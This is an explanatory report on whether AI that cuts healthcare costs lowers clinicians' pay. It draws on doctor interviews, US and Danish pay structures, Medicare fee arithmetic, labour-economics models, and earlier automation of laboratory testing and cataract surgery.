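# Does AI that cuts healthcare costs lower clinicians' pay? The evidence from earlier automation and from AI so far

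## The question and how clinicians are paid

Hospitals and medical practices use artificial intelligence (AI) to read scans, draft clinical notes, answer patients' messages and prepare bills, and they buy much of it to save money or staff time. Staff pay is among the largest costs in healthcare, so technology that saves labour may also raise or lower what clinicians earn. A clinician is anyone who treats or diagnoses patients under a professional qualification, including nurses, pharmacists and therapists as well as doctors. A doctor who uses software to see more patients may earn more, but an insurer may pay less per visit if it notices that visits are shorter. Most of the long-run evidence comes from earlier technologies, namely laboratory analysers, electronic health records and digital imaging.

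*AI in the Workplace* (Ghosh, Hassenzahl and Sadeghian, 2026) reports interviews with eight doctors, eight IT workers and eight restaurant workers. Three of the doctors believed that hospitals would recover the cost of acquiring AI by reducing salaries. Two expected no change, since they would still be the patient's main caregiver. Two others expected to earn less because patients would consult an AI doctor on their phones and stop coming in. The paper doesn't give the eighth doctor's view on pay. One of the IT workers argued that a company paying for both a tool that does part of a job and a person who does the rest will try to save money on the person.

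The interviews took place between January and April 2024, and the interviewers asked each person to imagine an AI of their own choosing and describe working with it. The answers are therefore expectations and don't show what AI has done to anyone's salary. The sample is also narrow. Six of the eight doctors worked in Asia and two in Europe, none of the interviewees were nurses, and only one regularly used AI tools, for research. Seven of the eight already thought they were underpaid, which may have influenced what they expected. Ghosh and colleagues write in their summary that healthcare workers anticipated lower pay as organisations offset the cost of AI, but only three of the eight doctors expected this.

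Still, the prediction is specific enough to check, and checking it requires knowing how money reaches clinicians in the first place.

### The main forms of pay

Salaried clinicians are paid a fixed sum however many patients they see. An AI scribe is software that listens to a consultation and drafts the note for the clinician to check and sign. If it lets a salaried doctor finish the day's notes an hour earlier, the doctor's pay that month stays the same. Any effect on pay would come when the employer next reviews the salary, and it may then be a smaller raise, which is much harder to spot than a cut.

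Many American employers tie part of a doctor's pay to output, counted in work relative value units (wRVUs), which measure the time and effort a doctor puts into a service. The contract sets a pay rate per wRVU and often a wRVU threshold, the number a doctor must produce before earning a productivity bonus. The family doctors' association, AAFP (2021), describes the usual package as a base salary plus a bonus that depends on factors such as wRVUs, money collected and quality. When Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older and disabled Americans, raised the wRVUs for office visits in 2021, AAFP advised employed doctors to ask whether their productivity targets would change too. An employer who raises the threshold can shrink the bonus without changing the salary or the rate.

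Under fee-for-service, an insurer or patient pays the practice for each service performed. A doctor who owns a share of the practice takes home a share of what remains after rent, wages and software. Owners are the only group whose income an AI subscription automatically reduces, because it comes out of their profit immediately. Any savings from the AI also go to them.

Nurses more often earn an hourly wage, and agency nurses and temporary doctors earn a rate that a staffing firm negotiates with the hospital. If software removes an hour of work from an hourly shift, the worker loses that income immediately. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants do many of the same tasks as doctors. About half of US medical groups pay them a straight salary or hourly wage, and about half pay them a salary plus incentives, according to *Provider Compensation and Productivity* (2026) from MGMA, the association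 of medical practice managers. Few groups pay them on volume alone.

Finally, a union and employers may negotiate a pay scale that covers a whole hospital, region or country. The scale can set salaries or hourly wages, and an individual hospital has limited room to depart from it.

### The American mix and a Danish contrast

Most American doctors are now paid by more than one of these methods. *Physician compensation methods* (Igwe, 2026) analysed a 2024 American Medical Association (AMA) survey of 5,000 doctors. It found that 60.8% were paid by more than one method, up from 51.0% in 2014, and only 19.0% by salary alone. Of all the doctors surveyed, 70.5% received at least part of their income from salary, 55.0% from personal productivity, 39.0% from bonuses for other things, and 27.9% from the practice's financial performance.

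The average shares of income vary a great deal with who owns the practice:

| Doctors, 2024 | Salary | Personal productivity | Practice's financial performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 58.2% | 28.0% | 7.0% |
| Employees | 69.5% | 21.9% | 2.5% |
| Owners | 35.0% | 40.8% | 18.2% |
| Working for a hospital | 74.7% | 15.0% | 2.5% |

The way physicians are paid also varies by specialty. On average, productivity accounts for 57.1% of an ophthalmologist's income and 52.6% of an orthopaedic surgeon's. The practice's financial performance accounts for 17.8% of a radiologist's income, a larger share than in any other specialty.

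These figures are doctors' own estimates, and they exclude solo practitioners, federal employees, doctors in training and anyone who provides under 20 hours of patient care a week. But a separate MGMA survey found similar results, with base salary making up about 68% of pay for primary care doctors and 76% to 79% for specialists.

About a quarter of an employed doctor's income depends on output or practice finances, and the rest changes only when someone renegotiates it. In MGMA's polling, 37% of medical groups review their method of paying doctors every year, and 25% have not updated it in three years or more. Any effect of AI on salaries could easily appear several years after the software is adopted, and a study that follows doctors for only six months after adoption would miss it.

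In Denmark, senior hospital doctors' pay hardly depends on output. Region Syddanmark's *Overenskomst for overlæger* (2026), a regional pay table, puts their base salary at 73,316 kroner a month from April 2026 and 76,311 after three years, plus a 20% pension contribution. Base salary rises with seniority, regardless of how many patients a doctor treats. Locally agreed supplements give hospitals some discretion.

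National bargaining sets Danish senior doctors' raises. Their union, Overlægeforeningen, reports general increases of 6.27% over three years against expected inflation of 4.4%, and a mechanism that keeps pay in line with the private sector (*OK 26 Gennemgang af resultatet overenskomstforhandlingerne*, 2026). A Danish hospital that wanted to recover the price of an AI system from senior doctors' base pay would have to negotiate the cut nationally, so it would find it far easier to leave a post unfilled.

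### One office visit, two payments

The American system uses the same unit in separate calculations of the fee Medicare pays and the wage an employer pays.

Take a follow-up visit of 30 to 39 minutes, which practices bill under code 99214. The doctor's work counts for 1.92 wRVUs, as a Minnesota health system lists it in CentraCare's *2021 wRVU’s* (2021). Medicare adds units for practice expenses, such as rent and staff, and for malpractice insurance. It then multiplies the total by a dollar amount, the Medicare conversion factor, a formula set out in CodingIntel's *2026 conversion factor*. For most doctors in 2026 that factor is $33.4009, according to ACC's *Dive Into the 2026 Medicare Physician Fee Schedule Final Rule* (2025), from the American College of Cardiology. The American Academy of Ophthalmology gives the visit 4.06 units in total in AAO's *Comparison 2025 vs 2026 Office Based Medicare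 Payments* (2025), so before regional adjustments:

4.06 × $33.4009 = $135.61

If the doctor sees the same patient in a hospital-based clinic, the total drops to 2.53 units and the fee to $84.50, according to a companion table in AAO (2026). The doctor's work still counts for 1.92 units. The total is lower because it includes less overhead, which Medicare pays the hospital for separately.

The doctor's pay comes from a different multiplication. In AMGA's *2026 Medical Group Compensation and Productivity Survey* (2026), from a trade association of large medical groups, the median family doctor earned $52.61 per wRVU in 2025. At that rate the visit is worth:

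1.92 × $52.61 = $101.01

The $52.61 is total pay, including salary and bonuses, divided by total wRVUs, so it is an average and individual contracts will differ. No rule links it to Medicare's rate of $33.4009 per unit. Medicare's formula assigns only $64.13 of the fee to the doctor's work (1.92 × $33.4009), while the doctor is paid $101.01, which in the hospital clinic is more than the entire professional fee. Employers can afford this because private insurers usually pay more than Medicare and because a hospital also earns money from the tests and admissions that follow a visit.

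Fees and an employed doctor's pay can therefore move separately. The conversion factor falls to $32.63 in January 2027 (Blake 2026, *New Medicare rule will cut pay for doctors*). Most of the decrease comes from the end of a temporary 2.5% increase that Congress had granted for 2026, according to KFF's *Medicare Physician Payments* (2026). If the visit keeps its 4.06 units, the practice will receive about $132.48, or $3.13 less. That lowers an owner's income at once. An employed doctor paid $52.61 per wRVU still earns $101.01 for the visit until the employer decides otherwise, so a headline about a cut in doctors' "pay" is about a cut in fees. But a cut in wRVUs, like the one Medicare made to most procedures and imaging in January 2026, can lower an employed doctor's measured output, and therefore the bonus, even in a year when fees rise.

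### Four outcomes

"Lower pay" can mean at least four things, and much of the disagreement about AI and clinicians' incomes comes from people measuring different ones.

Total pay is what a clinician earns in a year from all sources. The three doctors in the Ghosh interviews expected total pay to fall.

Pay after inflation is total pay adjusted for the rise in consumer prices. Median pay for primary care doctors in MGMA's data rose 2.23% in 2025 while prices rose 2.70%, so their pay after inflation fell by about half a per cent. An employer can recover the cost of software by keeping raises below inflation, without announcing a pay cut.

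Pay per unit of work is total pay divided by wRVUs, visits or hours. The best unit depends on the clinician. wRVUs make sense for an American surgeon and hours for a nurse. Whether pay appears to rise or fall can depend on the measure used. Five of the eight doctors whom Ghosh and colleagues interviewed expected AI to shorten their working week. If a doctor's hours fell by 10% and salary by 5%, total pay would fall but hourly pay would rise by more than 5%.

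The number of jobs has to be counted separately, because the pay of the people who remain doesn't account for those a hospital let go or never hired. The mix of jobs can also shift. In a November 2025 MGMA poll, 48% of medical groups had added nurse practitioners and physician assistants relative to doctors over the previous year, even though doctors' pay rose that year. They did so mostly because demand was growing and doctors were hard to recruit.

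These measures diverged in 2021, with no AI involved. Median pay across US medical groups rose by 3.7%, while output in wRVUs rose by 18.3% and pay per wRVU fell by 11.0%, according to AMGA's *Provider Pay, Productivity Trends in 2021 Diverged Widely from Previous Year* (2022). Part of the fall in pay per wRVU was an artefact of Medicare's decision to give the same visits more wRVUs. AMGA, which had collected the data under both the old and the new Medicare weights, attributed 7.2 percentage points of the extra output to that decision and 11.1 points to patients returning after the first year of the pandemic.

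## How a technology's cost or savings could change pay

In a competitive labour market, a hospital that buys an AI system for a fixed fee shouldn't be able to recover the fee by cutting doctors' pay. Suppose a doctor produces 5,000 wRVUs a year and earns $50 for each, or $250,000. The hospital buys an AI licence for $1 million a year, and pays the same whether it employs 200 doctors or 201. One more doctor still brings in as much money as before, and is still worth as much to a competing hospital across town. If the first hospital tries to recover its $1 million by offering $245,000, the other can gain by hiring the doctor at $250,000. The licence fee has to come from profits, prices or the rest of the budget.

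A subscription priced per doctor is slightly different, because it makes each additional doctor more expensive to employ. If the software costs $3,000 a year and adds more than that to what the doctor brings in, the doctor is worth more to the hospital than before, and competition should push pay up. If the software did nothing, the doctor would be worth $3,000 less, but a hospital wouldn't buy software it expected to do nothing.

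### When the cost does reach staff

This argument fails if the hospital has no other source of money. A public hospital on a fixed annual budget can't raise its prices or accept a lower profit, so it will probably pay for some of the software out of its staffing budget.

The closest evidence comes from hospitals that lost revenue, not hospitals that bought software. *How Do Hospitals Cope with Sustained Slow Growth in Medicare Prices?* (White and Wu, 2014) used hospital cost reports from 1996 to 2009 to estimate how hospitals responded when changes to Medicare's formula lowered their prices. Non-profit hospitals cut operating expenses by as much as they had lost in revenue, so their profits stayed the same. At for-profit hospitals, profits fell by the full amount of the lost revenue.

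For each dollar of Medicare revenue they lost, hospitals cut expenses by about $1.40, and about 60% of that was personnel costs, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Hospitals offset Medicare price cuts with spending cuts*. The cuts exceeded a dollar because other revenue fell too. AJMC's *Hospitals slash labor costs to make up for lost Medicare revenue* reports that hospitals eliminated 1.7 full-time jobs for every $100,000 they lost, a third of them nursing jobs. Together these figures imply personnel savings of about $84,000 per $100,000 of lost revenue, or $49,000 per eliminated job. That is a plausible annual cost for a hospital worker in those years, so job cuts could account for most of the savings, with little or no reduction in anyone's wage.

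Hospitals don't always respond this way. *Cost Shifting or Cost Cutting?* (1998) found that in the late 1980s they recovered every dollar of Medicare cuts by charging private insurers more. In the early 1990s they could no longer do this, so they reduced beds and nurses or sometimes closed. A Medicare cut is also harder on a hospital than a software purchase, because the hospital gets nothing in return.

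Pay can also fall at an employer that had been paying more than it needed to. *Who Profits from Patents?* (Kline, Petkova and colleagues, 2019) compared US firms whose first patent application was initially allowed with firms whose first application was initially rejected. A valuable patent raised a firm's surplus, roughly its wages plus profits, by about $12,400 per employee per year, and average earnings rose by about $3,700, or 30 cents of each extra dollar. Employees who were already at the firm when it applied received about 61 cents, while starting pay for new hires didn't change. If losses are shared in the same way, a software project that lost $2,000 per employee would lower average pay by about $600. But hospitals may well differ from these firms, which were small (the median had 17 employees) and sold new inventions.

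Doctors who own their practice pay for a technology out of their profit. *Who Values Human Capitalists' Human Capital?* (Gottlieb, Polyakova and colleagues, 2023) linked the national registry of doctors to tax records and found that business income makes up about a quarter of American doctors' earnings. Doctors underreport this income in surveys.

### Resetting the rate or the threshold

Employers may also try to keep what the technology saves. Suppose an AI tool lets the invented doctor produce 5% more in the same working hours:

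| | wRVUs | Pay rate per wRVU | Total pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tool | 5,000 | $50.00 | $250,000 |
| With the tool, contract unchanged | 5,250 | $50.00 | $262,500 |
| With the tool, rate reset | 5,250 | $47.62 | $250,000 |
| Rate reset, but output stays at the old level | 5,000 | $47.62 | $238,100 |

If the contract stays the same, the doctor earns $12,500 more. If the employer resets the rate so that total pay returns to $250,000, the doctor treats more patients for the same money, and pay per wRVU falls by 4.8%. At the reset rate, a doctor who gets no benefit from the tool, or who uses the time saved to go home earlier, earns about $11,900 less than before the hospital bought the tool (last row).

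The employer can do the same thing without changing the $50 rate. Suppose the contract pays a salary of $225,000 and a bonus of $50 for each wRVU above a threshold of 4,500. The doctor earns $250,000 at 5,000 wRVUs and $262,500 at 5,250. If the employer raises the threshold to 4,750, total pay returns to $250,000.

In *What's on My Mind*, a column for ear, nose and throat specialists, Bichey (2025) warns that future contracts could require more output for the same pay. This is one practice owner's prediction. Bichey also suggests that small practices paid from their own collections may keep the gains, because nobody above them sets their schedule.

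An employer can lower a salaried doctor's pay per unit of work without rewriting the contract, by booking more patients. At 5,250 wRVUs, a doctor on a fixed $250,000 salary also earns $47.62 per unit. Sparrow and Hatherley (2020), in *High hopes for Deep Medicine?*, expect managers to book more patients in both for-profit and public systems, because time per patient is easier to measure than care and public services have waiting lists to reduce. Bichey worries that managers will overestimate the gain, for example by filling schedules for a 400% rise in productivity when AI had produced a 200% rise.

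### Employers with few competitors

In a competitive market, the doctor could refuse the new rate and move to a hospital that still pays $50. Employers can hold pay down more easily when staff have few other places to go, which economists call monopsony power. It can exist even in a town with several hospitals. *Monopsony power in the labor market*, a review chapter, lists two sources besides a small number of large employers: people care about things other than pay, such as location or hours, and they don't hear about every vacancy.

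The standard formula for pay under monopsony is:

wage = value of marginal output × e/(1+e)

The value of marginal output is what one more worker adds to the employer's revenue after other costs. The term e measures how strongly labour supply responds to the wage. If an employer raises pay by 1%, the number of people willing to work there rises by e%. Townsend derives the formula by finding the wage that maximises profit. A 1% raise costs the employer 1% of the wage for everyone already on the payroll and brings in e% more staff, each of whom adds the value of their output minus their wage to profit. The employer stops raising pay where the cost equals the gain, and solving for the wage gives the formula. As e becomes very large, the wage approaches the full value of the worker's output, as in the competitive case.

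Suppose each of the doctor's wRVUs brings the employer $62.50 after other costs, for a total of $312,500 a year, and e is 4. Pay is then $312,500 × 4/5 = $250,000. If a tool raises the doctor's output by 5%, the total rises to $328,125 and pay rises to $262,500, the same raise as under the unchanged contract. The employer's margin also grows by 5%, from $62,500 to $65,625.

So monopsony power alone doesn't let the employer keep the whole gain. The employer keeps a fixed share of the doctor's output, and pay rises in proportion to that output. For pay to fall, e has to fall too. If a merger left doctors with fewer alternatives and e dropped from 4 to 3, pay would be $328,125 × 3/4, or about $246,100, which is less than before the tool arrived.

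Estimates of e vary widely with the period. For hospital nurses, *Monopsony Power in the Market for Nurses* (Sullivan, 1989) implies values of about 1.3 over one year and 3.8 over three. Under the formula, nurses would earn 56% of the value of their output using the one-year figure and 79% using the three-year figure. *Is There Monopsony in the Labor Market?* (Staiger, Spetz and Phibbs, 2010) used a change in nurses' wages at hospitals run by the Department of Veterans Affairs and estimated about 0.1 in the short run. The formula would then put nurses' wages at 9% of the value of their output, which isn't believable, because a hospital that paid so little would lose its nurses over the following years. The estimate makes more sense as evidence that few nurses change hospitals quickly. Nearby hospitals also changed their own wages in response, so nurses had less to gain from moving.

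### Lower fees from the payer

An insurer can take the saving before the employer does. Medicare's relative value units depend largely on how long a service takes, and most private insurers base their fees on the same scale. Dranove and Garthwaite point out in *AI, the Health Care Value Chain, and the Future of the Physician* that if AI makes a doctor's skill less scarce but the service takes just as long, the relative fee doesn't fall. The fee can fall if the service takes less time, as happened when laboratory tests and cataract surgery became faster.

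If Medicare cut the wRVUs for each service by 4.8%, the doctor who now does 5% more would be back at 5,000 wRVUs. At $50 each, total pay would be $250,000, the same as after the employer's reset. Pay per wRVU would still be $50, so a study that tracked only that rate would find no change, even though pay per visit had fallen.

The pass-through, meaning how much of a fee change ends up in doctors' pay, is easier to measure. Gottlieb and colleagues used Medicare's frequent revisions to its units, which affect doctors differently depending on the services they perform. A 10% increase in Medicare's payment rate raised the earnings of doctors aged 40 to 55 by 2.4%. Private insurers tend to follow Medicare, and about $25 of each additional $100 in spending across all types of insurance went to doctors personally. If cuts work like increases, a 5% cut in Medicare's rate would lower the invented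 doctor's $250,000 by about $3,000.

### Cheaper staff and easier work

A tool may also let someone with less training do part of a doctor's job. Dranove and Garthwaite give the examples of pink eye and ear infections, for which a doctor's expertise may add little once software can recommend the treatment. They argue that in an ordinary market, doctors' fees for this work would fall, and doctors might keep doing it for less. But medical fees adjust slowly, which gives insurers and employers more reason to send these patients to a nurse practitioner instead. The slow adjustment protects doctors' pay for each service, but it can leave them with fewer services to provide.

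If the clinic moved 500 wRVUs of routine visits away from a doctor who could now produce 5,250, the doctor would be left with 4,750 and would earn $237,500 at $50 each. Whether pay falls depends on how many other patients are waiting. A doctor who fills the freed time with more complicated cases could earn as much as before or more.

Pay may also fall because a job has become more pleasant. In their model, Kline and colleagues make the standard assumption that new hires accept lower wages where working conditions are better. A doctor who hates writing notes in the evening might prefer $245,000 at a clinic with an AI scribe to $250,000 at one without. The effect should weaken as scribes become common, because a clinic can't attract doctors with something that every clinic offers. Pay would then stay lower only if easier work increased the total supply of clinicians, for instance by persuading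 people to retire later or enter the profession. Medical schools and hospitals offer a limited number of training places, so the supply of doctors can't grow quickly. Other clinical occupations have fewer such limits.

### The tasks that remain

Other forces push pay up, and economists usually start their analysis with the tasks that make up a job. Acemoglu and Restrepo (*Journal of Economic Perspectives*, 2019) treat production as a set of tasks that people or machines can perform. When a machine takes over a task, employers need fewer people for it (the displacement effect). But production also becomes cheaper or better, so employers may want more of the work that people still do (the productivity effect). New tasks can also appear, such as checking an AI-drafted note.

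In this framework, automation always lowers labour's share of an industry's income, but pay can still rise if the total grows enough. NBER's *New Insights on Past and Present Impacts of Automation* explains that wages come under pressure when displacement is larger than the productivity effect. A mediocre tool is therefore a danger to pay. If it replaces an hour of a clinician's work but costs nearly as much as that hour, the clinician loses work and the saving is too small to create much new demand for clinicians.

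Pay also depends on which tasks disappear. In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2025) argue that removing a job's simpler tasks raises the average skill the remaining work requires, so fewer people qualify and wages rise, while removing the most expert tasks lets more people qualify and lowers wages. Their main example is two clerical jobs that computers changed. Accounting clerks lost basic bookkeeping but kept the problem-solving. Between 1980 and 2018, their average hourly pay after inflation rose from $13.07 to $18.17, while their number fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million. Software took over much of the work that inventory clerks needed training for, but they still did the counting and stocking. Inventory clerks' pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43, and their number grew from 538,000 to 1.48 million.

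The same pattern held across 303 US occupations. In *Beyond Job Displacement* (2026), the two economists report that wages rose by 18% when an occupation's required expertise rose by one standard deviation, a measure of the typical spread between occupations. They measured expertise by how specialised the vocabulary was in each job's task descriptions. A study of job postings in 39 countries provides some early support from the AI period. Klein Teeselink and Carey found that the launch of ChatGPT predicted slightly higher wages over the next two and a half years in jobs where AI could do the lower-skill tasks (cited in *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*, 2026).

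By this logic, an AI scribe should help doctors' pay, since typing notes is among the least expert things a doctor does. It should hurt the pay of the human scribes some clinics employ, because writing notes is their expert task. AI that interprets scans takes over work much closer to the core of a radiologist's training, but Kellogg Insight's *Will AI Eventually Replace Doctors?* notes that radiologists also discuss results with other staff and explain risks to patients. The effect also depends on whether AI assists clinicians or works alone. In the model in *When Better Artificial Intelligence Widens the Adoption Gap in Health Care* (2026), providers gain while AI assists them and lose paid reviews once it works alone.

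The theory needs some adjustment for medicine because, even if software makes diagnosis easier, the law still requires doctors to have a degree and a licence. An influx of workers lowered inventory clerks' pay, but it can affect doctors only indirectly, when employers or regulators move a task to another profession. A nurse practitioner who takes on harder work should earn more, because Autor and Thompson find that adding expert tasks to an occupation predicts higher wages.

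### Demand, scarcity and billing

Whether a more productive doctor earns more or makes a colleague redundant depends heavily on demand. A group of 100 doctors like the one in the example would produce 500,000 wRVUs. If each can do 5% more but the number of patients doesn't change, the group needs only about 95 doctors. If enough patients are waiting, the group keeps all 100 and bills for 25,000 more wRVUs.

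Autor and Thompson assume in their model that a 1% fall in price increases the quantity people buy by more than 1%. They acknowledge that the number of accounting clerks may have declined simply because customers already had all the bookkeeping they wanted. Healthcare demand responds differently because insured patients rarely pay the full price, and Medicare's fee doesn't fall when one clinic becomes more efficient. Shorter waits probably affect demand more than lower prices do. A specialty with a six-month waiting list can absorb a lot of extra capacity before anyone loses work.

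Limited training places also strengthen the position of doctors already in practice. In Gottlieb and colleagues' model, existing doctors keep the full gain from higher payment rates because newcomers can't enter quickly and compete it away. When the fee for a procedure rose by 10%, existing doctors performed only about 4% more of it. Pay cuts can partly reverse over a longer period, because Dranove and Garthwaite expect lower pay to discourage people from becoming doctors, which would raise fees for the services that still require one. But they also note that physicians are so specialised that other careers may pay them far less, so many would stay in medicine after a cut.

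But they might leave their employer. Resetting the rate saves the employer $12,500 a year on the hypothetical doctor. At the innovative firms that Kline and colleagues studied, replacing an experienced employee cost roughly as much as a new hire earns in a year. If replacing the doctor costs $250,000, a rise of five percentage points in the yearly chance of the doctor leaving would cancel the saving. Hospitals that struggle to recruit have good reason to let the doctor keep the $12,500.

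Finally, the doctor can earn more without seeing more patients. If an AI scribe records details that a hurried doctor would have left out, the clinic may be able to bill the same visit at a more complex, higher-priced level. This is called an increase in coding intensity. If the average visit counts for 5% more wRVUs, the doctor in the example reaches 5,250 wRVUs and earns $262,500 with the same number of patients. The extra money comes from insurers and patients, not from lower costs of care. Insurers are likely to object once they notice, and a fee cut or stricter audits could follow.

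### What each route predicts

Several of these routes could operate at once, and a rise in total pay doesn't rule out the downward ones. They leave different traces:

| Route | Total pay | Pay per wRVU | What else to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed licence fee in a competitive market | No change | No change | Lower profits or higher prices |
| Capped budget | Small raises | Falls if output rises | Unfilled posts, even where the tool saves nothing |
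| Surplus-sharing employer | Falls if the tool loses money | Falls | Long-serving staff lose more than new hires |
| Owner-doctors | Falls or rises with the tool's net result | Moves with income | An immediate change |
| Rate or threshold reset | Returns to about the old level | Falls | A change when contracts come up for renewal |
| Fee cut by the payer | Falls, first for owners | No change if Medicare cuts the wRVUs themselves | Lower pay per visit, including for doctors without the tool |
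| Cheaper staff take over tasks | Falls unless other patients fill the time | Little change | More nurse practitioners per doctor |
| Monopsony power | Rises with output unless e falls | Little change unless e falls | Lower pay where staff have fewer alternatives |
| Easier work | Falls or grows slowly | Falls | Fewer resignations and faster recruitment |
| More demand and scarce staff | Rises | Steady or rising | Hiring continues and waits get shorter |
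| More expert remaining tasks | Rises | Rises | More complex work, possibly fewer jobs |
| Higher billing | Rises | No change | More wRVUs per visit but no more visits |

A study's choice of comparison can hide some of these effects. Many studies use difference-in-differences, which compares the change among adopters of a technology with the change among non-adopters over the same period. This method can detect the effect of an employer resetting its own contracts, but it will largely miss a national fee cut, because Medicare lowers the fee for every doctor who performs the service, whether or not they use the tool that made it faster.

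## Fee cuts after laboratory tests and cataract surgery became faster

Laboratory tests and cataract surgery both became much faster decades before AI. Doctors gained at first, because their pay depended on volume and fees had not yet fallen. Years later, Medicare cut what it paid for both.

### Analysers and the pathologist's share

Before automation, technicians measured out blood samples and chemicals by hand. Leonard Skeggs offered the American company Technicon a design for an automatic analyser in 1950 and again in 1953, according to the Royal College of Pathologists' *Object 48*. The resulting AutoAnalyzer went on sale in 1957. It pumped samples through tubing one after another, added the chemicals and measured the reaction. Hainline (1963), in the Cleveland Clinic's journal, credited it with bringing full automation to clinical chemistry. The first model handled 20 samples at a time,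 and machines that could run more types of test followed in 1969 and 1974, according to Medical Laboratory Observer's *The power of laboratory automation*.

Pathologists, the doctors who run hospital laboratories, were well placed to benefit because many had contracts for a share of the laboratory's revenue. *Hospital-Based Physicians* (Steinwald, 1980) describes these contracts. The most common type gave them a fixed percentage of the laboratory's billings, before expenses. A pathologist with a 10% share of a laboratory that billed $500,000 a year would earn $50,000. If an analyser let the laboratory sell twice as many tests at the same price, the pathologist would earn $100,000, despite taking a direct part in only a small fraction of the tests.

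The hospital usually paid for the machine. In a 1977 survey, a hospital or clinic covered some or all of the equipment costs for 86% of pathologists who weren't on a salary. Three of the doctors in the Ghosh interviews expected the reverse with AI.

In 1976–77, pathologists on percentage contracts earned an average of $79,571 after expenses, compared with $74,737 for those paid a fee for each service and $53,196 for those on a salary. The contract probably explains only part of the gap, because salaried pathologists received more benefits and more often worked at teaching hospitals, where doctors tend to earn less. The percentage figure also comes from only 29 pathologists. Steinwald thought a surge in demand for tests was a plausible reason for the high incomes, but analysers weren't the only cause of the surge. Over a third of doctors told the AMA in 1976–77 that the threat of malpractice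 suits had led them to order more tests and procedures.

Percentage contracts were already declining when Medicare acted against them. In three surveys from 1965, between 48% and 62% of pathologists had such a contract, compared with 15% in 1977–78. Some of the drop may have occurred because the later survey counted a fixed percentage of each charge as a fee. But Medicare had also made the contracts less convenient from 1966 by requiring hospitals to separate a doctor's professional services from the hospital's own.

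The Tax Equity and Fiscal Responsibility Act of 1982 went much further and stopped Medicare from recognising most percentage contracts as a hospital cost. Under the regulations that followed in 1983, pathologists could bill Medicare as doctors only for services to an individual patient, such as examining a tissue sample. Supervising routine tests became a hospital cost, so pathologists had to negotiate payment for it with the hospital. The College of American Pathologists challenged the rules in court and lost. Also in 1983, Medicare began paying hospitals a fixed sum per inpatient stay, so extra tests during a stay no longer brought in extra money. In 1984 Congress put outpatient tests on a fee schedule.

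About 25 years had passed since the first AutoAnalyzer. Steinwald's income figures end in 1977, too early to measure what pathologists lost, but they give a rough upper limit. If the type of contract accounted for the whole gap in earnings, moving from a percentage to a salary would have cut a pathologist's income by a third.

### Cataract surgery before and after the first cuts

Cataract surgery replaces the clouded lens of the eye with an artificial one. *Medicare Cataract Implant Surgery* (Gottlober and Bautista, 1986), a report for the health department's inspector general, found that a standard operation took 20 to 30 minutes by the mid-1980s, down from hours. Surgeons had better equipment and used local instead of general anaesthetic. Patients who would once have spent three to six days in hospital went home the same day. A surgeon could do 10 to 15 operations a day. The number of operations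 Medicare paid for rose from about 327,000 in 1981 to 816,000 in 1985.

Fees had gone up while the operation became faster. Medicare paid the surgeon between $960 and $2,000 per operation, so a day of ten operations brought in at least $9,600. Ten of the 38 surgeons in the inspectors' sample received $1 million or more from Medicare in 1984, though they had to pay for staff and equipment out of that. The sample came from surgeons and centres that billed for lenses, so it probably included too many high-volume surgeons.

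The assistant surgeon, who typically received 20% of the surgeon's fee, was in a weaker position because the surgeons the inspectors interviewed agreed that a technician or nurse could do the job. The inspectors recommended that Medicare stop paying for assistants in routine cases, and Congress took this up in its next budget law. Between 1986 and 1989, the share of operations with an assistant fell from 18.0% to about 14% in the areas where surgeons' fees fell most, and from 5.6% to about 2% where they fell least.

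Those figures come from *Physician Reaction to Price Changes* (Lee and Mitchell, 1994), which examined the first two cuts to the surgeon's own fee. In January 1987 Congress lowered Medicare's local ceilings on cataract fees by 10%, though not below 75% of the national average. In April 1988, as part of a package of cuts to "overvalued" procedures, it lowered them by another 2%, and by up to 15% more in expensive areas. Some surgeons already charged less than the ceiling, and the floor protected cheaper areas, so the average fee fell by only 2.9% between 1986 and late 1988.

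Because the cuts varied by area, Lee and Mitchell could compare places with large and small reductions. The third row below multiplies their figures for fees and operations:

| Change, 1986–89 | Largest fee cuts | Middle group | Smallest fee cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fee per operation | −7.3% | −1.4% | +2.4% |
| Number of operations | +5.7% | +18.4% | +12.4% |
| Total fees for the operation | −2.0% | +16.8% | +15.1% |
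| Surgeon's other services to the same patients | +18.7% | +23.9% | +0.6% |

Where fees fell most, surgeons did slightly more operations and took in slightly less money for them. They also provided many more other services, such as a second procedure on the same day or in the following three months. Lee and Mitchell read this as evidence that surgeons made up for part of the cut. That evidence is weakened by the middle group, where other services grew fastest although fees barely changed. Only two of the six types of procedure in the study showed significant signs of such an offset. Taken together, the "overvalued" procedures grew substantially more slowly in volume after the 1987 law, according to *Omnibus Budget Reconciliation Act of 1987* (1993).

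### From the 1992 fee schedule to 2020

In 1992 Medicare began replacing fees based on past charges with fees based on relative value units. The new system raised fees for most office visits and lowered them for many operations. The fee for cataract surgery fell 17.4% between 1992 and 1994, according to Healthcare Economist's *Effect of Decreasing Medicare Reimbursement Rates on Cataract Surgeries* (2010), a summary of research by Mitchell, Hadley and Gaskin.

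Medicare then lowered the value it assigned to the surgeon's work in the operation itself, from 10.52 to 8.52 wRVUs in 2013 and to 7.35 in 2020. Review of Ophthalmology's *Medicare Proposes Another Cut in Cataract Reimbursement* described the second cut when it was proposed. The fee dropped from $654 to $557. According to Walton's *The Current State of Reimbursement*, the stated reason was that the average operation had become shorter. Complex cataract operations lost less, going from 11.08 to 10.25 wRVUs.

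The American Academy of Ophthalmology puts the fee for cataract surgery at about $952 in 1994, so it fell by 41% over the next 26 years. Consumer prices rose by about 75% over the same period, so the drop was about two-thirds after inflation. The fee has fallen further since then, and in 2025 it was nearly 20.5% below its 2018 level (Ophthalmology Management, 2025).

### Were the time estimates any good?

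Medicare mostly relies on doctors to report how long their services take. An AMA committee asks specialty societies to survey their members, and those societies appoint 22 of the committee's 32 members. Skopec and Berenson (2025) report in *Why the Medicare physician fee schedule misvalues fee levels* that Medicare has accepted 85% of the committee's recommendations on the value of doctors' work since 2010. They argue that the surveys are unreliable because few doctors respond, and respondents know their answers will affect their incomes. The questionnaire may also show a service's current value, which could encourage doctors to give answers close to it.

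The errors mostly favour doctors. The committee assumes that a colonoscopy takes about 65 minutes, but direct measurements put it at about 30. It allows six minutes for interpreting an electrocardiogram, but a time-and-motion study found that doctors typically spend under 15 seconds. In Medicare's first five-year review, which began in 1994, the committee recommended a lower value for only 10.6% of the services it examined, and in the second, for 3.6%. The AMA responds that committee members serve as experts and don't represent their own specialties.

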